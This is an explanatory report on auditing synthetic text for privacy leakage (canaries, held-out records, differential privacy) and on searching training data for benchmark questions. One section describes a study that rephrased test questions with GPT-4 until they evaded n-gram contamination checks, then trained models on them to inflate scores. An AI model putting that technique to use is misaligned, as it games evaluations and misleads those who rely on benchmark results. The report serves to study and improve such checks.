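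The researchers made most of their canaries by prompting Gemma to write a plausible e-mail from a large American energy company around the year 2000. They varied the sampling temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more probable as it rises. At a temperature of 0.8, the canaries were believable messages about topics such as a delayed propane delivery. At 2.0 they began normally and then broke down into nonsense, and at 3.0 they were mostly a jumble of words and scripts. To make these canaries, the researchers needed to know only roughly what the private e-mails were like.

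Each canary's score is the usual reference-model score from membership inference, with the original Gemma as the reference for the second model. Training on synthetic e-mails may raise the scores of all canaries, planted or not, because the second model gets better at Enron's style. Only the difference between the two groups is evidence of leakage. Mitchell and colleagues summarize this difference with a number called μ, which they calculate from the true-positive and false-positive rates at a given threshold:

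μ = z(true-positive rate) − z(false-positive rate)

The function z converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve. For example, z(75%) is about 0.67 and z(25%) is about −0.67. An attack that catches 75% of planted canaries and wrongly flags 25% of the others therefore has a μ of about 1.35. Guessing gives a μ of zero, and perfect separation would give 7.17 with this number of canaries. The researchers try many thresholds and report the largest μ.

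The table compares the new attack with a 2-gram attack on the same synthetic e-mails. The last column gives the share of planted canaries that the new attack detected at a false-positive rate of 1%.

| Canaries | Copies of each | μ, 2-gram attack | μ, second model | Caught by second model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real Enron e-mails | 10 | 0.23 | 1.45 | 12.3% |
| Real opening, unusual ending | 10 | 0.27 | 2.04 | 17.2% |
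| Temperature 0.8 | 10 | 0.13 | 1.87 | 17.2% |
| Temperature 2.0 | 10 | 0.16 | 2.50 | 32.7% |
| Random tokens | 10 | 0.20 | 0.61 | 2.4% |
| Real opening, unusual ending | 3 | 0.21 | 0.39 | 2.1% |
| Temperature 0.8 | 3 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 2.8% |
| Temperature 2.0 | 3 | 0.16 | 0.36 | 2.4% |

With ten copies, the second model detected far more than the 2-gram attack did. An auditor relying on the 2-gram attack would have found little or nothing, as would one relying on 8-grams in the earlier study.

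Reporting the largest μ makes the results look somewhat better than they are. If the two groups followed bell curves 2.5 apart, the attack would catch 57% of the canaries at a false-positive rate of 1%, but it caught 32.7%. Taking the maximum also makes chance look like signal. If an attack flagged 30 canaries and 20 of them happened to be planted, μ would be about 0.23, so most of the 2-gram results could be noise.

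The comparison is also unfair to the 2-gram attack. The new attack subtracts the original model's score, which corrects for canaries that are easy to predict. The 2-gram attack lacked this correction because Mitchell and colleagues left out the reference models that Meeus and colleagues had used. Some of the gap may therefore come from the correction rather than from the second model's ability to combine faint traces.

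### A conflict between the pseudocode and the prose

The paper's pseudocode passes the planted canaries to the step that trains the second model, and a comment there describes training on "synthetic data with canaries". But the main text and the appendix say that the second model trained only on the synthetic e-mails. The difference matters because if the second model had trained directly on the canaries, the attack would detect them even if the synthetic text had leaked nothing.

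The results fit the prose description better than the pseudocode. When Mitchell and colleagues trained a model directly on ten copies of each canary, its scores could separate some types of canary perfectly. Training the second model for five passes over data containing the canaries should have produced similarly high scores. Instead, μ never rose much above 2.5, and it fell below 1 when the first model had seen only three copies. The pseudocode is probably a mistake, but anyone who reuses the method should keep the canaries out of the second model's training data.

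### Reconstructing part of a canary

Mitchell and colleagues also tested whether the second model could complete a canary. They gave it the first 50 tokens, had it write the next ten with greedy decoding and counted the edits needed to turn the result into the true text. They varied the number of edits allowed from zero to five, so at the loosest setting half of the tokens could be wrong. To discount lucky guesses, they subtracted the number of unplanted canaries that the model completed within the same limit.

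They report a significant excess of planted canaries, largest for those written at a temperature of 0.8, but show its size only in a chart. An attacker would already need to know most of the canary, but the second model was never trained on the canaries themselves, so any specific information it had about their endings must have come through the synthetic e-mails.

Some of the canaries' wording therefore probably passed into those e-mails. The researchers do not report how many n-grams the canaries and the synthetic text shared, so their experiment does not show directly that the synthetic text would have passed a copying check. The 2-gram attack was weak, which suggests that full copies were rare, since a complete copy of a canary with many odd word pairs should have stood out. The counts from Meeus and colleagues are better evidence that leakage and low overlap can occur together.

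### Repetition, unusual text and the value of withholding the model

Both studies repeated their canaries many times, which strongly affects the results. With three copies instead of ten, Mitchell and colleagues' attack caught at most 2.8% of the planted canaries at a false-positive rate of 1%. They did not test the synthetic text with single copies. Zhao and colleagues planted canaries between one and 64 times, attacked the fine-tuned models directly, and also found that leakage generally rose with repetition. An owner whose records each occur once can reasonably object that these experiments overstate the risk.

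But information about one person often occurs more than once. The housing agency in Lin and colleagues' study held 63,142 notes on 1,682 clients, or about 38 per client on average. A client's diagnosis or history may recur in many of these notes, although the notes are not copies of one another, and Shilov and colleagues found that inexact copies add less to memorization than exact ones do. Repetition is also not always necessary. In *Subgroup Membership Inference Audits of Differentially Private Synthetic Text*, Sun, Schlegel and colleagues (2026) added atypical real records only once each and still reached AUCs of about 0.79 to 0.80 on three of four datasets from the synthetic text alone, although they chose the best of 32 measures in hindsight.

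Real records were also detectable, so the results are harder to dismiss on the grounds that the canaries were unusual. Real movie reviews gave an AUC of 0.741, close to the best result for any design. Real Enron e-mails were harder to detect than most of the artificial ones, but the second model still caught 12.3% of them, about 12 times as many as guessing would.

The number of canaries could be a more serious problem. Ten copies each of 3,000 canaries made up 6.4% of the Enron training data. If the fine-tuned model reproduced that mix, over 6,000 of its 100,000 synthetic e-mails would resemble canaries, or about two for each one planted. Few real datasets contain such a large proportion of repeated records. Canaries can also make the synthetic text less useful. When Meeus and colleagues planted 500 unusual canaries 12 times each, the accuracy of the classifier trained on synthetic reviews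 fell from 91.5% to 89.3%.

Owners are right that publishing only text is much safer than publishing the model. In Meeus and colleagues' experiments, a canary had to occur 8 to 16 times as often to be as easy to detect from the text as from the model. Mitchell and colleagues also found a large gap. This is a good reason to keep the model private, but it doesn't show that the text leaks nothing about individual records. The size of the gap also depends on the attack, and a better one, such as the second-model attack, can recover much more from the same text. The 2-gram attack became stronger when Meeus and colleagues gave it more synthetic text, so an owner who keeps publishing new batches from the same model may gradually lose some of the protection.

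The attackers in these studies also knew more than most outsiders would. They had the exact text of each canary and only had to decide whether it had been in the training data. Meeus and colleagues' attacker could also train reference models on the rest of the private data. Still, a former employee or a relative might have a copy of one patient's note. Confirming that the note was among a psychiatric clinic's records would reveal something about the patient, even if the published text contained none of the note's sentences.

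The main practical limit of canaries is that an owner has to plant them before training, so an auditor who receives a finished release cannot use them. Canaries measure how much the process can leak about planted records, but they do not identify the real people whose records left a trace in the synthetic text.

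## Auditing synthetic text against held-out records

An owner can audit a release without planting canaries by keeping some real records out of the generator's training data. If a detail from one of these held-out records appears in the synthetic text, the match is probably a coincidence, so the number of these matches suggests how many matches with the training records are also coincidental. Unlike a canary test, this comparison can also point to real people whose details appeared in the release.

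### Counting coincidences

Amin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Phantoms and Disclosures*, designed such an audit at Google. They assign each record by coin flip to a training half or a held-out half, and generate synthetic text from the training half only. They then list the rare features of both halves, which are details that occur in only one record of the whole collection, such as a phone number or a particular run of 11 to 20 words, and search the synthetic text for each one.

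A match between the synthetic text and the training half may be a real disclosure. A match with the held-out half is called a "phantom disclosure". A generator can produce one because it learned a general pattern, such as the local area code, because it could already produce realistic phone numbers, or because its base model was trained on a web copy of the held-out record. The auditor doesn't need to know which, since a coin flip assigned each record to its half, so each cause is equally likely to produce a match with either half. As in a canary audit, this random assignment allows a counterfactual test with a single run.

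If the generator learned nothing from individual records, about half of the N matches should come from the training half. The audit rejects this hypothesis, called "zero learning", if the number of matches from the training half, T, satisfies

T ≥ N/2 + √(½ × ln(1/α) × Σdᵢ²)

Here dᵢ is the number of matches from record i, and α is the accepted risk of a false alarm, usually 5%. The square root allows for chance variation.

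The same counts give a bound on differential privacy (DP), a mathematical limit on how much one record can change what an owner releases. In its simplest form, DP with parameter ε means that adding or removing any one record changes the probability of any output by a factor of at most e^ε. At ε = 0, individual records have no influence. To find the smallest ε consistent with the matches, the auditor takes the share that came from the training half, subtracts the allowance for luck as a share of N, and calls the result A. Then, with 95% confidence,

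ε ≥ ln(A ÷ (1 − A))

In one test, Amin and colleagues had Google's Gemini 3 Flash rewrite LinkedIn job postings, with instructions to leave out personal information and avoid exact sentences. A detection tool found 121 matching pieces of personal data, 116 from the training half and five from the held-out half. If nothing had been learned from the training half, each half would be expected to supply 60.5. Allowing about 15 more for luck gives a threshold of about 75, far below the 116 found. The training half supplied 95.9% of the matches, and subtracting 12.3 percentage points for luck leaves A = 0.836, so ε is at least ln(0.836 ÷ 0.164), or 1.63.

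The five held-out matches suggest that about 111 of the 116 were real disclosures. But the whole collection contained about 33,000 unique pieces of personal data, so only about 0.7% of those in the training half reappeared. Reporting that percentage alone would have made the release look safe.

The table adds three other cases. The thresholds follow from the bounds that Amin and colleagues published.

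| Data and method | Type of match | Training half | Held-out half | Training matches needed to reject zero learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job postings, rewritten | Personal data | 116 | 5 | 75 |
| New York Times comments, rewritten | Runs of words | 1,358 | 10 | 1,621 |
| Financial documents, fine-tuned without DP | Personal data | 492 | 271 | 423 |
| Financial documents, fine-tuned with DP | Runs of words | 7,269 | 6,424 | 7,844 |

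### Why 1,358 matches out of 1,368 were not enough

For the New York Times comments, over 99% of the matches came from the training half, but the test did not reject the hypothesis of zero learning. The threshold for rejection was higher than the total number of matches, so the test could not have rejected it even if every match had come from the training half.

Matches come in blocks because the audit counts every run of 11 to 20 words separately. One copied passage of 50 words produces 355 matches, all on the same side of the split. The published bound implies that the matches were about as concentrated as if three comments had supplied equal shares. Three comments would all land in the training half by chance one time in eight.

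Amin and colleagues also scored individual comments. Counting matching runs of words gave an AUC of 0.73. Measuring the similarity in meaning between a real comment and the closest synthetic one gave an AUC of 0.93 and raised the bound on ε to 5.28. On the same data, the 2-gram canary attack of Meeus and colleagues had an AUC of only 0.51. The 0.93 figure covers the 5% of comments least like the others, and the two halves became harder to tell apart when the researchers included more ordinary comments.

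The rewritten comments kept the substance of the originals but changed the wording. One reader had written that FIFA never punished Colombian football clubs owned by drug traffickers. The closest synthetic comment made the same point about the same clubs. A search for long n-grams would probably find no match between the two, but anyone who knew the original would recognize it in the synthetic version.

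Gemini received each comment in its prompt and wrote one replacement, so information leaked straight from the record to the release without any model having to memorize the comments. An extraction attack on Gemini would not reveal this leak, so the auditor has to test the output of the whole process.

### High overlap without detectable leakage

By contrast, the financial documents produced many matches but little evidence of memorization. Amin and colleagues fine-tuned a small model on them with DP and generated 100,000 synthetic documents. These contained 13,693 runs of at least 11 words that each occurred in only one real document. An auditor without a held-out set would probably have reported serious copying. But 47% of the matches were with documents the model had never trained on, and chance could explain the excess in the training half. Scoring individual documents did not distinguish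 the training half from the held-out half either, with AUCs of 0.52 and 0.50.

Another program generated these documents from 82 prompts, and many of them follow the same patterns, which probably explains the coincidences. The test could also have missed a small leak, because it would have rejected the hypothesis of no learning only if at least 57% of the matches came from the training half.

Without differential privacy, the model's output contained 763 matching pieces of personal data, 492 of them from the training half. Amin and colleagues count the 271 held-out matches, just over 35% of the total, as phantoms. But the training half should contain about as many coincidental matches as the held-out half, so fewer than half of the 492 training matches, about 221, are likely to be real disclosures.

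Some of their other figures for this model cannot be right. The training half supplied only 58% of the matching runs of words, yet they report that its share was at least 82.7% after allowing for chance. The bound on ε that they derive from the 82.7% figure, 1.56, is therefore too high.

The audit requires the owner to set records aside before generating any text, which many already do to validate their models. The records should also be split by person. If one patient has notes in both halves, a diagnosis that appears in several of them is not unique to one record, so the audit does not count it.

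### Distance to the closest record

Owners of tabular data, such as a census or a list of bank customers, often use a simpler comparison with held-out records. The distance to closest record (DCR) measures how far each synthetic row is from the most similar real row, usually by adding up the differences between their fields, so an exact copy has a distance of zero.

*Holdout-Based Fidelity and Privacy Assessment of Mixed-Type Synthetic Data* (2021) proposes measuring the distance from each synthetic row to the nearest training row and to the nearest row in an equally large held-out set. If about 50% of the synthetic rows are closer to a training row, the generator has probably not copied its training data. The paper also warns owners not to delete exact copies afterwards, because in a very large release the missing row would reveal that the record was in the training data. Another common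 version of the test uses only the 5th percentile of the distances to the training rows, and the release passes if that figure is at least as large as the corresponding figure for held-out rows.

Companies rely on similarity tests to support their privacy claims. *The Inadequacy of Similarity-based Privacy Metrics* (Ganev and De Cristofaro, 2023) examined 12 vendors of synthetic data. Eleven claimed that their products complied with privacy regulations, and all 12 used some similarity-based measure or filter. Five did not offer differential privacy.

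Yao, Krčo and colleagues (2025), in *The DCR Delusion*, checked whether releases that pass these tests are safe. They generated more than 10,000 synthetic datasets with three older kinds of generator, trained on census and banking data. In seven of nine combinations of generator and data, every dataset passed. To attack a record, they trained 1,000 generators, half of them with that record, and learned how its presence changed the output. For one combination in which every dataset had passed, they attacked all 1,000 training records. The attack had an AUC of at least 0.8 for 54 of them and at least 0.6 for 200. Where some datasets failed the test, the attack worked equally well on those that passed, so passing was no evidence of safety.

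The most exposed record belonged to the only person in the data whose country of birth was "Holland-Netherlands". That value appeared in 92% of the synthetic datasets when the training data included this person, and in none when it didn't. The distance test missed this because country of birth was only one of 15 fields, and the synthetic rows that contained the value were not the closest ones to the real row.

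The similarity test that worked on the New York Times comments measures the distance from each unusual real record to the closest synthetic one. The usual distance-to-closest-record (DCR) test instead starts from the synthetic rows and summarizes their distances in one figure, so a few exposed people hardly affect the result.

Ganev and De Cristofaro showed that the tests themselves can leak data. Some products let a user generate data repeatedly and see the privacy scores each time. An attacker who submits the same data with and without one row can tell from the change in the score whether that row matches a real record. Ganev and De Cristofaro used this kind of access to reconstruct 78% to 100% of the most unusual training records. The attack also worked on generators trained with DP, because the scores were computed from the raw data without added noise. Someone who has only a published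 file cannot carry out this attack, but an owner should not give users a tool that compares new output with the real records.

In *A Consensus Privacy Metrics Framework for Synthetic Data* (Pilgram, Dankar and colleagues, 2025), a panel of 13 privacy experts agreed that nobody should use similarity measures on their own to report the privacy of synthetic data. The panel considered only tabular data, but its reasons apply at least as well to text, because the same fact can be written in many more ways.

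### What differential privacy adds

While an audit gives only a lower bound on leakage, DP gives an upper bound that holds against every attack, including ones that nobody has invented. The full definition compares two datasets, D and D′, that differ by one record. For every set of possible outputs S,

P(output from D is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(output from D′ is in S) + δ

where δ is a very small allowance for failure. The usual way to achieve this for a language model is DP-SGD, a training method that limits how much each example can change the weights and adds random noise to every update. The guarantee then covers any amount of text that the model writes.

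The definition also limits a membership inference attack's true-positive rate to at most about e^ε times its false-positive rate. The table shows the best result any attack could achieve at several values of ε, ignoring δ.

| ε | Most members caught at a false-positive rate of 1% | Highest possible AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6% | 0.62 |
| 1 | 2.7% | 0.73 |
| 2 | 7.4% | 0.88 |
| 4 | 55% | 0.98 |
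| 8 | over 99.9% | over 0.999 |

A small ε therefore gives strong protection, while an ε of 8 guarantees almost nothing. The model trained on financial documents had an ε of 10 and the audit's lower bound was zero, so its true leakage could be almost anything from none to nearly complete. It was probably small, since DP-SGD usually leaks much less than its worst case, but this belief rests on the audit, not the guarantee. Pilgram and colleagues' panel agreed that ε adequately measures risk only when it is close to zero, and that owners should test DP releases like any others.

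The guarantee also depends on what counts as one record. If a housing agency has 38 notes about a client and applies DP with ε = 1 to each note, the guarantee for the client can be as weak as ε = 38. To protect people, a data owner has to count everything about one person as one record when applying DP.

### Who remains exposed

To find out which records are most at risk, Sun and colleagues audited particular groups, such as records with unusual content or rare labels, and compared them with random records. Their best attacks on the unusual records had AUCs of about 0.8 on most datasets without DP, but only 0.52 to 0.65 with DP-SGD at ε between 0.5 and 4. They conclude that some leakage remains at every level of DP they tested, and that a tenth of the records accounts for about 40% of it.

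The fall in leakage is convincing, but the evidence that some leakage remains is weak. Each AUC came from 100 releases, about half of which included a target record, and Sun and colleagues reported the best of 32 measures. With so few releases, the best of 32 useless measures could easily reach an AUC of 0.6. At ε = 0.5, they report identifying 16% of members at a false-positive rate of 5%. The maximum under differential privacy is about 14% in this experiment, so unless the training was faulty, chance explains at least part of the result.

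The 40% figure has a similar problem. Sun and colleagues compare it with the 10% that a perfectly even spread would give, but they could score only 19 to 36 records per group, so the top tenth was two to four records. If the scores of 28 records were pure noise from a normal distribution, the top three would still hold about 44% of the positive total. Sun and colleagues describe the evidence that DP concentrates leakage as suggestive.

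Their direct comparison of unusual and random records is more informative. On European legal texts without differential privacy, they identified 50% of the unusual training records and 12% of the random ones at a false-positive rate of 5%. With differential privacy, on posts about drug side effects, the rates were 7% and 3%. That difference could be due to chance, although the unusual records still ranked higher overall.

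Two studies support the recommendation of Pilgram and colleagues' panel to test all records, because neither found a reliable way to pick out the vulnerable ones in advance. Sun and colleagues found no property, such as length or unusual content, that reliably predicted which records would leak, although their groups were too small to detect a weak relationship. Yao and colleagues tried a published score for choosing vulnerable records, and it missed many of them. An auditor who tests all records can still report the worst cases separately.

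### Rewriting compared with training defences

Zhao and colleagues compared several ways to protect records that an owner wants to train a model on. They used 5,000 artificial patient records and the planted medicines described earlier. They measured how easily a fine-tuned model could predict each medicine from the start of the record or from a question about the patient.

Direct fine-tuning produced the most capable models, but they generally leaked the most. Models trained using DP-SGD with ε = 8 leaked much less but were considerably less capable. Goldfish, which leaves some tokens out of the training objective, kept most of the capability but gave little protection. Having another model rewrite the records first balanced capability and privacy better, especially when that model was told to replace any rare detail that might identify the patient. With GPT-5.5 as the rewriter, this protection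 held even for records that occurred 64 times.

In one example, a plain paraphrase kept the patient's name, address and made-up medicine, while the privacy-aware version changed all three. It replaced the medicine with imatinib, a cancer drug, although the patient's listed problems were high blood pressure and tooth decay. Such substitutions protect the patient but could mislead researchers studying treatments.

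These results do not conflict with the leak in the New York Times comments. Zhao and colleagues tested whether a model could recall one planted detail, while Amin and colleagues tested whether the rewritten text revealed which records it came from. A rewrite can remove the rare medicine and still follow the rest of a patient's history closely enough for a relative to recognize it. Rewriting also gives no formal guarantee of privacy, so its safety depends on the rewriter detecting what is distinctive about each record.

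### What counts as anonymous

Owners want a clean audit mainly for legal reasons. As Rijo explains in *Explaining de-identification* (2026), the law regulates data that identifies a person. In the United States, the HIPAA privacy rule lets health organizations either remove 18 listed kinds of identifier or have an expert determine and document that the risk of identifying anyone is very small. The rule does not set a threshold for n-gram overlap or distance, though an expert could consider such measures along with other evidence.

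The legal position in Europe is less settled. *Navigating the Grey Zone*, from the synthetic health data research project SYNTHIA, describes the legal status of such data as a grey zone. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, took comments on a draft of its *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* until 30 October 2026. According to Chatzitheodorou's *It's all 'relative'*, the draft treats the same data as anonymous for one organization and personal for another, depending on the means each is reasonably likely to use to identify someone. Under that approach, an overlap score could not establish whether data is anonymous, because the score is the same whoever receives the data.

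The EDPB has also warned against copying a solution from one case to another. In a May 2026 letter about plans to make Google's parent company share search data with rivals, its chair, Anu Talus, wrote that the proposed measures might not be enough for anonymity in other circumstances and stressed the need to evaluate their effect in practice.

There is no agreed threshold for acceptable membership inference risk. Pilgram and colleagues' panel agreed with 10 of the 11 statements it voted on, but was uncertain about the one that proposed a numerical threshold for this risk.

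### An order of work for the auditor

1. Before generation, split the records at random by person and set one half aside. Plant canaries in the training half if the owner allows it.
2. List the details that would do harm if they leaked, including single words such as a rare diagnosis, and search the release for each one.
3. Count the matches with both halves, and report how many people they come from.
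4. Compare every real record with the closest synthetic one by meaning as well as wording. Report how many members this identifies at a low false-positive rate, and give separate results for unusual records.
5. If the owner used DP, state ε and whether it covers one record or one person. Report the audit's lower bound beside it.
6. Ask who will receive the data and what they already know about the people in it.
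7. Repeat the audit whenever the owner changes the generator or publishes a new release.

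## Searching training data for benchmark questions

To check a benchmark score for contamination, one compares the benchmark with the training data. Usually only the developer can do this, because few developers publish their data. Many developers search the data before training and delete the matches, a step they call decontamination. They then cite the search as evidence that the model's scores are genuine.

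### A developer's pipeline

*K2-Horizon* (2026) describes one of these pipelines in detail. It covers a family of open models, most of them trained on 22 trillion tokens. The developers searched for benchmark questions as follows:

1. They split each benchmark item into a question, an answer and, for some tests, a passage to read.
2. They built an index of short token sequences from these parts, using 8-grams for the questions.
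3. They looked for the indexed sequences in every training document and extended each match token by token.
4. They scored the overlap, giving rare sequences more weight and requiring a closer match for short items.
5. They deleted the whole document if it scored 0.85 or more.

This removed 88,625 documents with 197,149 matches, and the developers still had two datasets to finish. Even in the worst dataset, only 0.026% of documents were contaminated. About 87% of the matches scored at least 0.95, so the pipeline mostly found near-exact copies. The developers acknowledge that it misses paraphrased or translated questions. This is a serious gap for these models because about 10 trillion of their training tokens are synthetic, and much of their public web data consists of machine-generated rephrasings, translations and question-answer pairs.

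The developers searched the training data for questions from 208 benchmarks but removed matches only for the 18 on which they report results. Anyone who later tests the models on one of the other benchmarks cannot rely on this cleaning.

Other developers use different rules. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing a document if it contains at least 30% of a benchmark item's distinct 13-grams. For a 50-token question with 38 distinct 13-grams, the threshold is 12, which a document would reach by copying 24 consecutive tokens. The *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024) describes a filter that uses both 13-grams and 7-grams but is meant to ignore common exam phrases, such as the answer options "i only" and "ii only".

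Pipelines can also fail because of ordinary mistakes. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that the first version of its pipeline missed the reading test SQuAD because of a preprocessing error. That version also mishandled DROP, whose short questions make sense only with a passage. The developers found complete validation or test sets in existing public datasets, often with the benchmark's text pasted into a template. They focused on the later stages of training because earlier research suggested that models memorize most strongly near the end.

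Some benchmark authors make the search easier by adding a canary string, a unique sequence of characters that marks their files. Developers can delete any document that contains the string, and a model that reproduces it has probably trained on the benchmark. But as Zhang and colleagues point out, many copies of the questions lack the string, and anyone can remove it. Benchmark questions also often come from older sources that never contained it, and a paraphrase or translation would normally lose it. A page that only discusses the string can cause a false alarm.

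### Leaked questions, answers and context

The effect of a leak depends on which part of the benchmark item is in the training data. A leaked passage usually gives the model little advantage, as with the DROP passages in GPT-3's training data. A question leaked without its answer can become familiar to the model but does not supply the answer. If the question and answer both leak, the model can recall the answer.

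An answer can also leak without the question's original wording. *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (Yang, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a question from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, that asks what meat is in a Reuben sandwich. The training dataset FLAN contains a description of the sandwich that mentions corned beef, followed by a reworded version of the question. The two-word answer is too short for a long n-gram search to find, and if the benchmark stores it as the letter C, searching for that would produce many false matches.

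*Olmo 3* searches mainly for the benchmark question, and uses matches with the answer or passage as supporting evidence when the question is short or edited. For multiple-choice questions, it matches the full text of the answers instead of their letters. *K2-Horizon* gives a lower score to documents that contain the question but not the rest of the item. This reduces false alarms but may leave some of those documents in the data.

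### Rephrasing a test until it passes the check

Yang and colleagues also showed in 2023 that a developer could train on a test and still pass an n-gram check. They had a strong language model, such as GPT-4, rephrase each test question, and try again if the check still found a match. For example, the original and rephrased versions of a mathematics problem about a woman who sells her ducks' eggs share no more than four consecutive words, but they have the same numbers and answer.

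They then fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 and Code Llama, each with 13 billion parameters, on the rephrased questions.

| Benchmark | Score before | Score after training on rephrased questions |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 54.8 | 85.9 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 28.7 | 95.3 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 36.0 | 81.1 |

Yang and colleagues describe these scores as on par with GPT-4's. GPT-4, then one of the strongest models, scored 67.0 on HumanEval. Training on a Chinese translation of MMLU also raised the MMLU score, to 80.9.

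Yang and colleagues deliberately trained models on rephrased test questions, and for MMLU the models went through the rephrased test 16 times. Accidental contamination would usually make up a much smaller share of the training data. They also report that a 10-gram check detected none of the rephrased questions, but this was almost guaranteed because they had kept only versions that passed such a check. The experiment shows that a model can learn a test from copies the check misses, but not how often the check misses copies that occur naturally.

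To look for rephrased test questions in existing training data, they used embeddings to find the training items most similar to each question, then had GPT-4 decide whether any was a rephrased version. They found rephrased versions of 31 of the 164 HumanEval problems in a 4-gigabyte sample of The Stack, a public collection of code, and of 21 in CodeAlpaca, a set of programming exercises written by an OpenAI model. One of the CodeAlpaca exercises was to add up the numbers from 1 to n, which is so common that it may not have come from HumanEval.

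They also found training and test problems that differed only in their names and numbers, and left open whether these count as contamination. The answer greatly affects how well any filter appears to work.

### What embeddings and judges get wrong

Embedding searches usually rank texts by cosine similarity, which measures how closely two embeddings point in the same direction. A high value can mean two texts contain the same question, or only that they are about the same topic. Yang and colleagues found that a similarity threshold of 0.8 might work for abstract algebra but would miss rephrased sociology questions. Lowering it to 0.4 would flag many unrelated algebra questions.

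To measure this trade-off, Xin (2026), in *What Should We Remove?*, compared about 1.67 million items from 16 public collections of mathematics problems with six benchmarks. Two reviewers labelled a sample of the possible matches without knowing which rules had flagged them. The percentages in the table come from collections and benchmark questions that Xin had set aside for a final test.

| Rule | Contaminated pairs found | Flagged pairs that were contaminated | Items removed from all 16 collections |
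|---|---|---|---|
| Exact or near-exact match | 7% | 100% | 82 |
| The same, plus n-grams and MinHash | 30% | 70% | 1,021 |
| The same, plus cosine similarity of at least 0.80 | 99% | 16% | 16,067 |
| Language model judges many of the unclear cases | 98% | 98% | 1,314 |

In a separate sample of 59 items removed by the 0.80 threshold, 52 were different problems from those in the benchmarks. Raising the threshold reduced these errors but left more real copies in the data.

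For a pair that the n-gram rule does not flag, the likelihood ratio is about 0.71. For a pair that the rule using a judge does not flag, it is about 0.02, which is strong evidence against contamination. But Xin could count only duplicates that at least one of the searches found, so the true sensitivity of every rule may be lower. Precision also varied. In the other part of the sample, only 18% of the pairs that the n-gram rule flagged were contaminated.

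There are too many pairs of training documents and benchmark questions for a judge to compare them all, so another method has to make a shortlist first. The pipeline in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), a report on NVIDIA models, uses both n-grams and embeddings to make the shortlist. Its judge then checks for copies, paraphrases, leaked answers and leaked methods. The developers tested the judge on more than 10,000 altered versions of questions from two benchmarks, including cropped, paraphrased and translated ones, mixed with a similar number of unrelated questions from the same fields. The judge recognized 87.5% of the altered questions from one benchmark and 79.1% from the other, and wrongly flagged one unrelated question.

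These figures give likelihood ratios of about 0.13 and 0.21, so a clean result from this pipeline deserves considerable weight. However, natural duplicates may be harder to recognize than these artificial ones. The pipeline removed 20,671 samples, about 0.09% of the total, from the real post-training data (used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning after pretraining). These samples matched 6% of the benchmark questions.

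### A search of Olmo 3's training data

In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched for semantic duplicates on a much larger scale. They call a training item a semantic duplicate of a test item if learning to solve the first is enough to solve the second, however different the wording.

They searched a 1% sample of Olmo 3's pretraining data and all of its post-training data, about 260 gigabytes of text in total. Computing the embeddings took about two days on eight H100 processors. Nearly all of this text came from the 1% sample, so embedding the full pretraining data would have taken roughly 200 days on the same processors.

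Their main results cover 257 problems from MBPP, a benchmark of short Python exercises for beginners, and 468 from CodeForces, a benchmark of competition problems. For each problem, they took either the 100 closest texts or a random 100 from the most similar 0.1% of each of five training datasets. Google's Gemini 3 Flash judged each pair of problem and text, and the larger Gemini 3 Pro checked the pairs that Flash flagged.

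Every MBPP problem had at least one semantic duplicate, as did 75.9% of the CodeForces problems. The closest match was a duplicate for only 28.4% of the CodeForces problems, so a shallower search would have found far fewer. Almost no pairs with a cosine similarity below about 0.35 were duplicates, but even above 0.8, between 15% and 40% of pairs were not duplicates.

The researchers labelled 190 pairs by hand to check the first judge. It recognized at least 96% of the pairs that posed the same task. When the test problem was a special case of the training problem, it missed 30.4% of the CodeForces pairs and 16.5% of the MBPP pairs. It wrongly accepted at most 5.5% of the pairs that were not duplicates.

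Spiesberger and colleagues conclude that their figures are lower bounds. They searched only 1% of the pretraining data, so the full data probably contains more duplicates. But even a low false-alarm rate can produce false matches when a judge checks many pairs. The first judge accepted about 4.5% of the unrelated MBPP pairs in the hand-labelled sample. At that rate, a problem with no real duplicates would have a 99% chance of at least one false match among 100 candidates. The second judge should have removed many of these errors, although it was not fully independent because it was given the first judge's reasoning.

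The finding that every MBPP problem had a duplicate is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. About 40% of the MBPP candidates from the top 0.1% were duplicates, which is more convincing because false alarms alone would produce far fewer.

The evidence for CodeForces is weaker. If the judges examined 100 candidates from each dataset for every problem, they confirmed 1,150 of 234,000 pairs, or about 0.5%. The hand-labelled sample had only 23 CodeForces pairs of each type, too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of 0.5%, which could account for all the matches. Many of the matches are probably real, however, because duplicates were more common among the most similar texts and a quarter of the confirmed pairs were near-verbatim copies or paraphrases.

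### How many duplicates the usual filters removed

Spiesberger and colleagues then ran published decontamination methods on the pairs they had confirmed. The table gives the share of pairs that each method removed.

| Method | CodeForces | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's 50-character match | 6.52% | 0.27% |
| GPT-3's 13-gram match | 6.09% | 0.10% |
| Olmo 3's full pipeline | 5.83% | 0.10% |
| Claude Opus 4.5's full pipeline | 0.78% | 0.04% |
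| MinHash and 13-gram containment | 0.09% | 0.00% |
| Code embeddings | not tested | 0.20% |
| All methods combined, including one for cloned code | 10.87% | 0.57% |

If the best single method has a sensitivity of 6.5% on CodeForces and wrongly flags 1% of other pairs, the likelihood ratio of a clean result is

(1 − 0.065) ÷ (1 − 0.01) ≈ 0.94

An auditor who initially thought there was a 30% chance that a training item duplicated a test question would lower this only to about 29% after a clean result. With all the methods combined and the same false-alarm rate, a clean result would be 0.90 times as likely for a duplicate as for a non-duplicate. For MBPP, this ratio would be about 1, so a clean result would be almost no evidence against duplication.

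These ratios apply to a single pair. If a question had ten duplicates and the filter caught or missed each one independently, the best method would catch at least one about half the time. Removing only one would still leave nine in the data.

### Does the comparison treat the filters fairly?

The researchers selected these pairs by embedding search, which may have put the filters at a disadvantage. An n-gram search can easily find a test question quoted in a long web page, but the page's embedding may differ a lot from the question's. The embedding search could therefore have missed some of the copies that n-gram filters are best at finding. The Olmo 3 developers had also already cleaned part of the data, so many of the easiest copies were probably gone. Both problems make the filters look worse than they would on raw data, though the second matters less to an auditor who wants to know what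 is left in a cleaned dataset.

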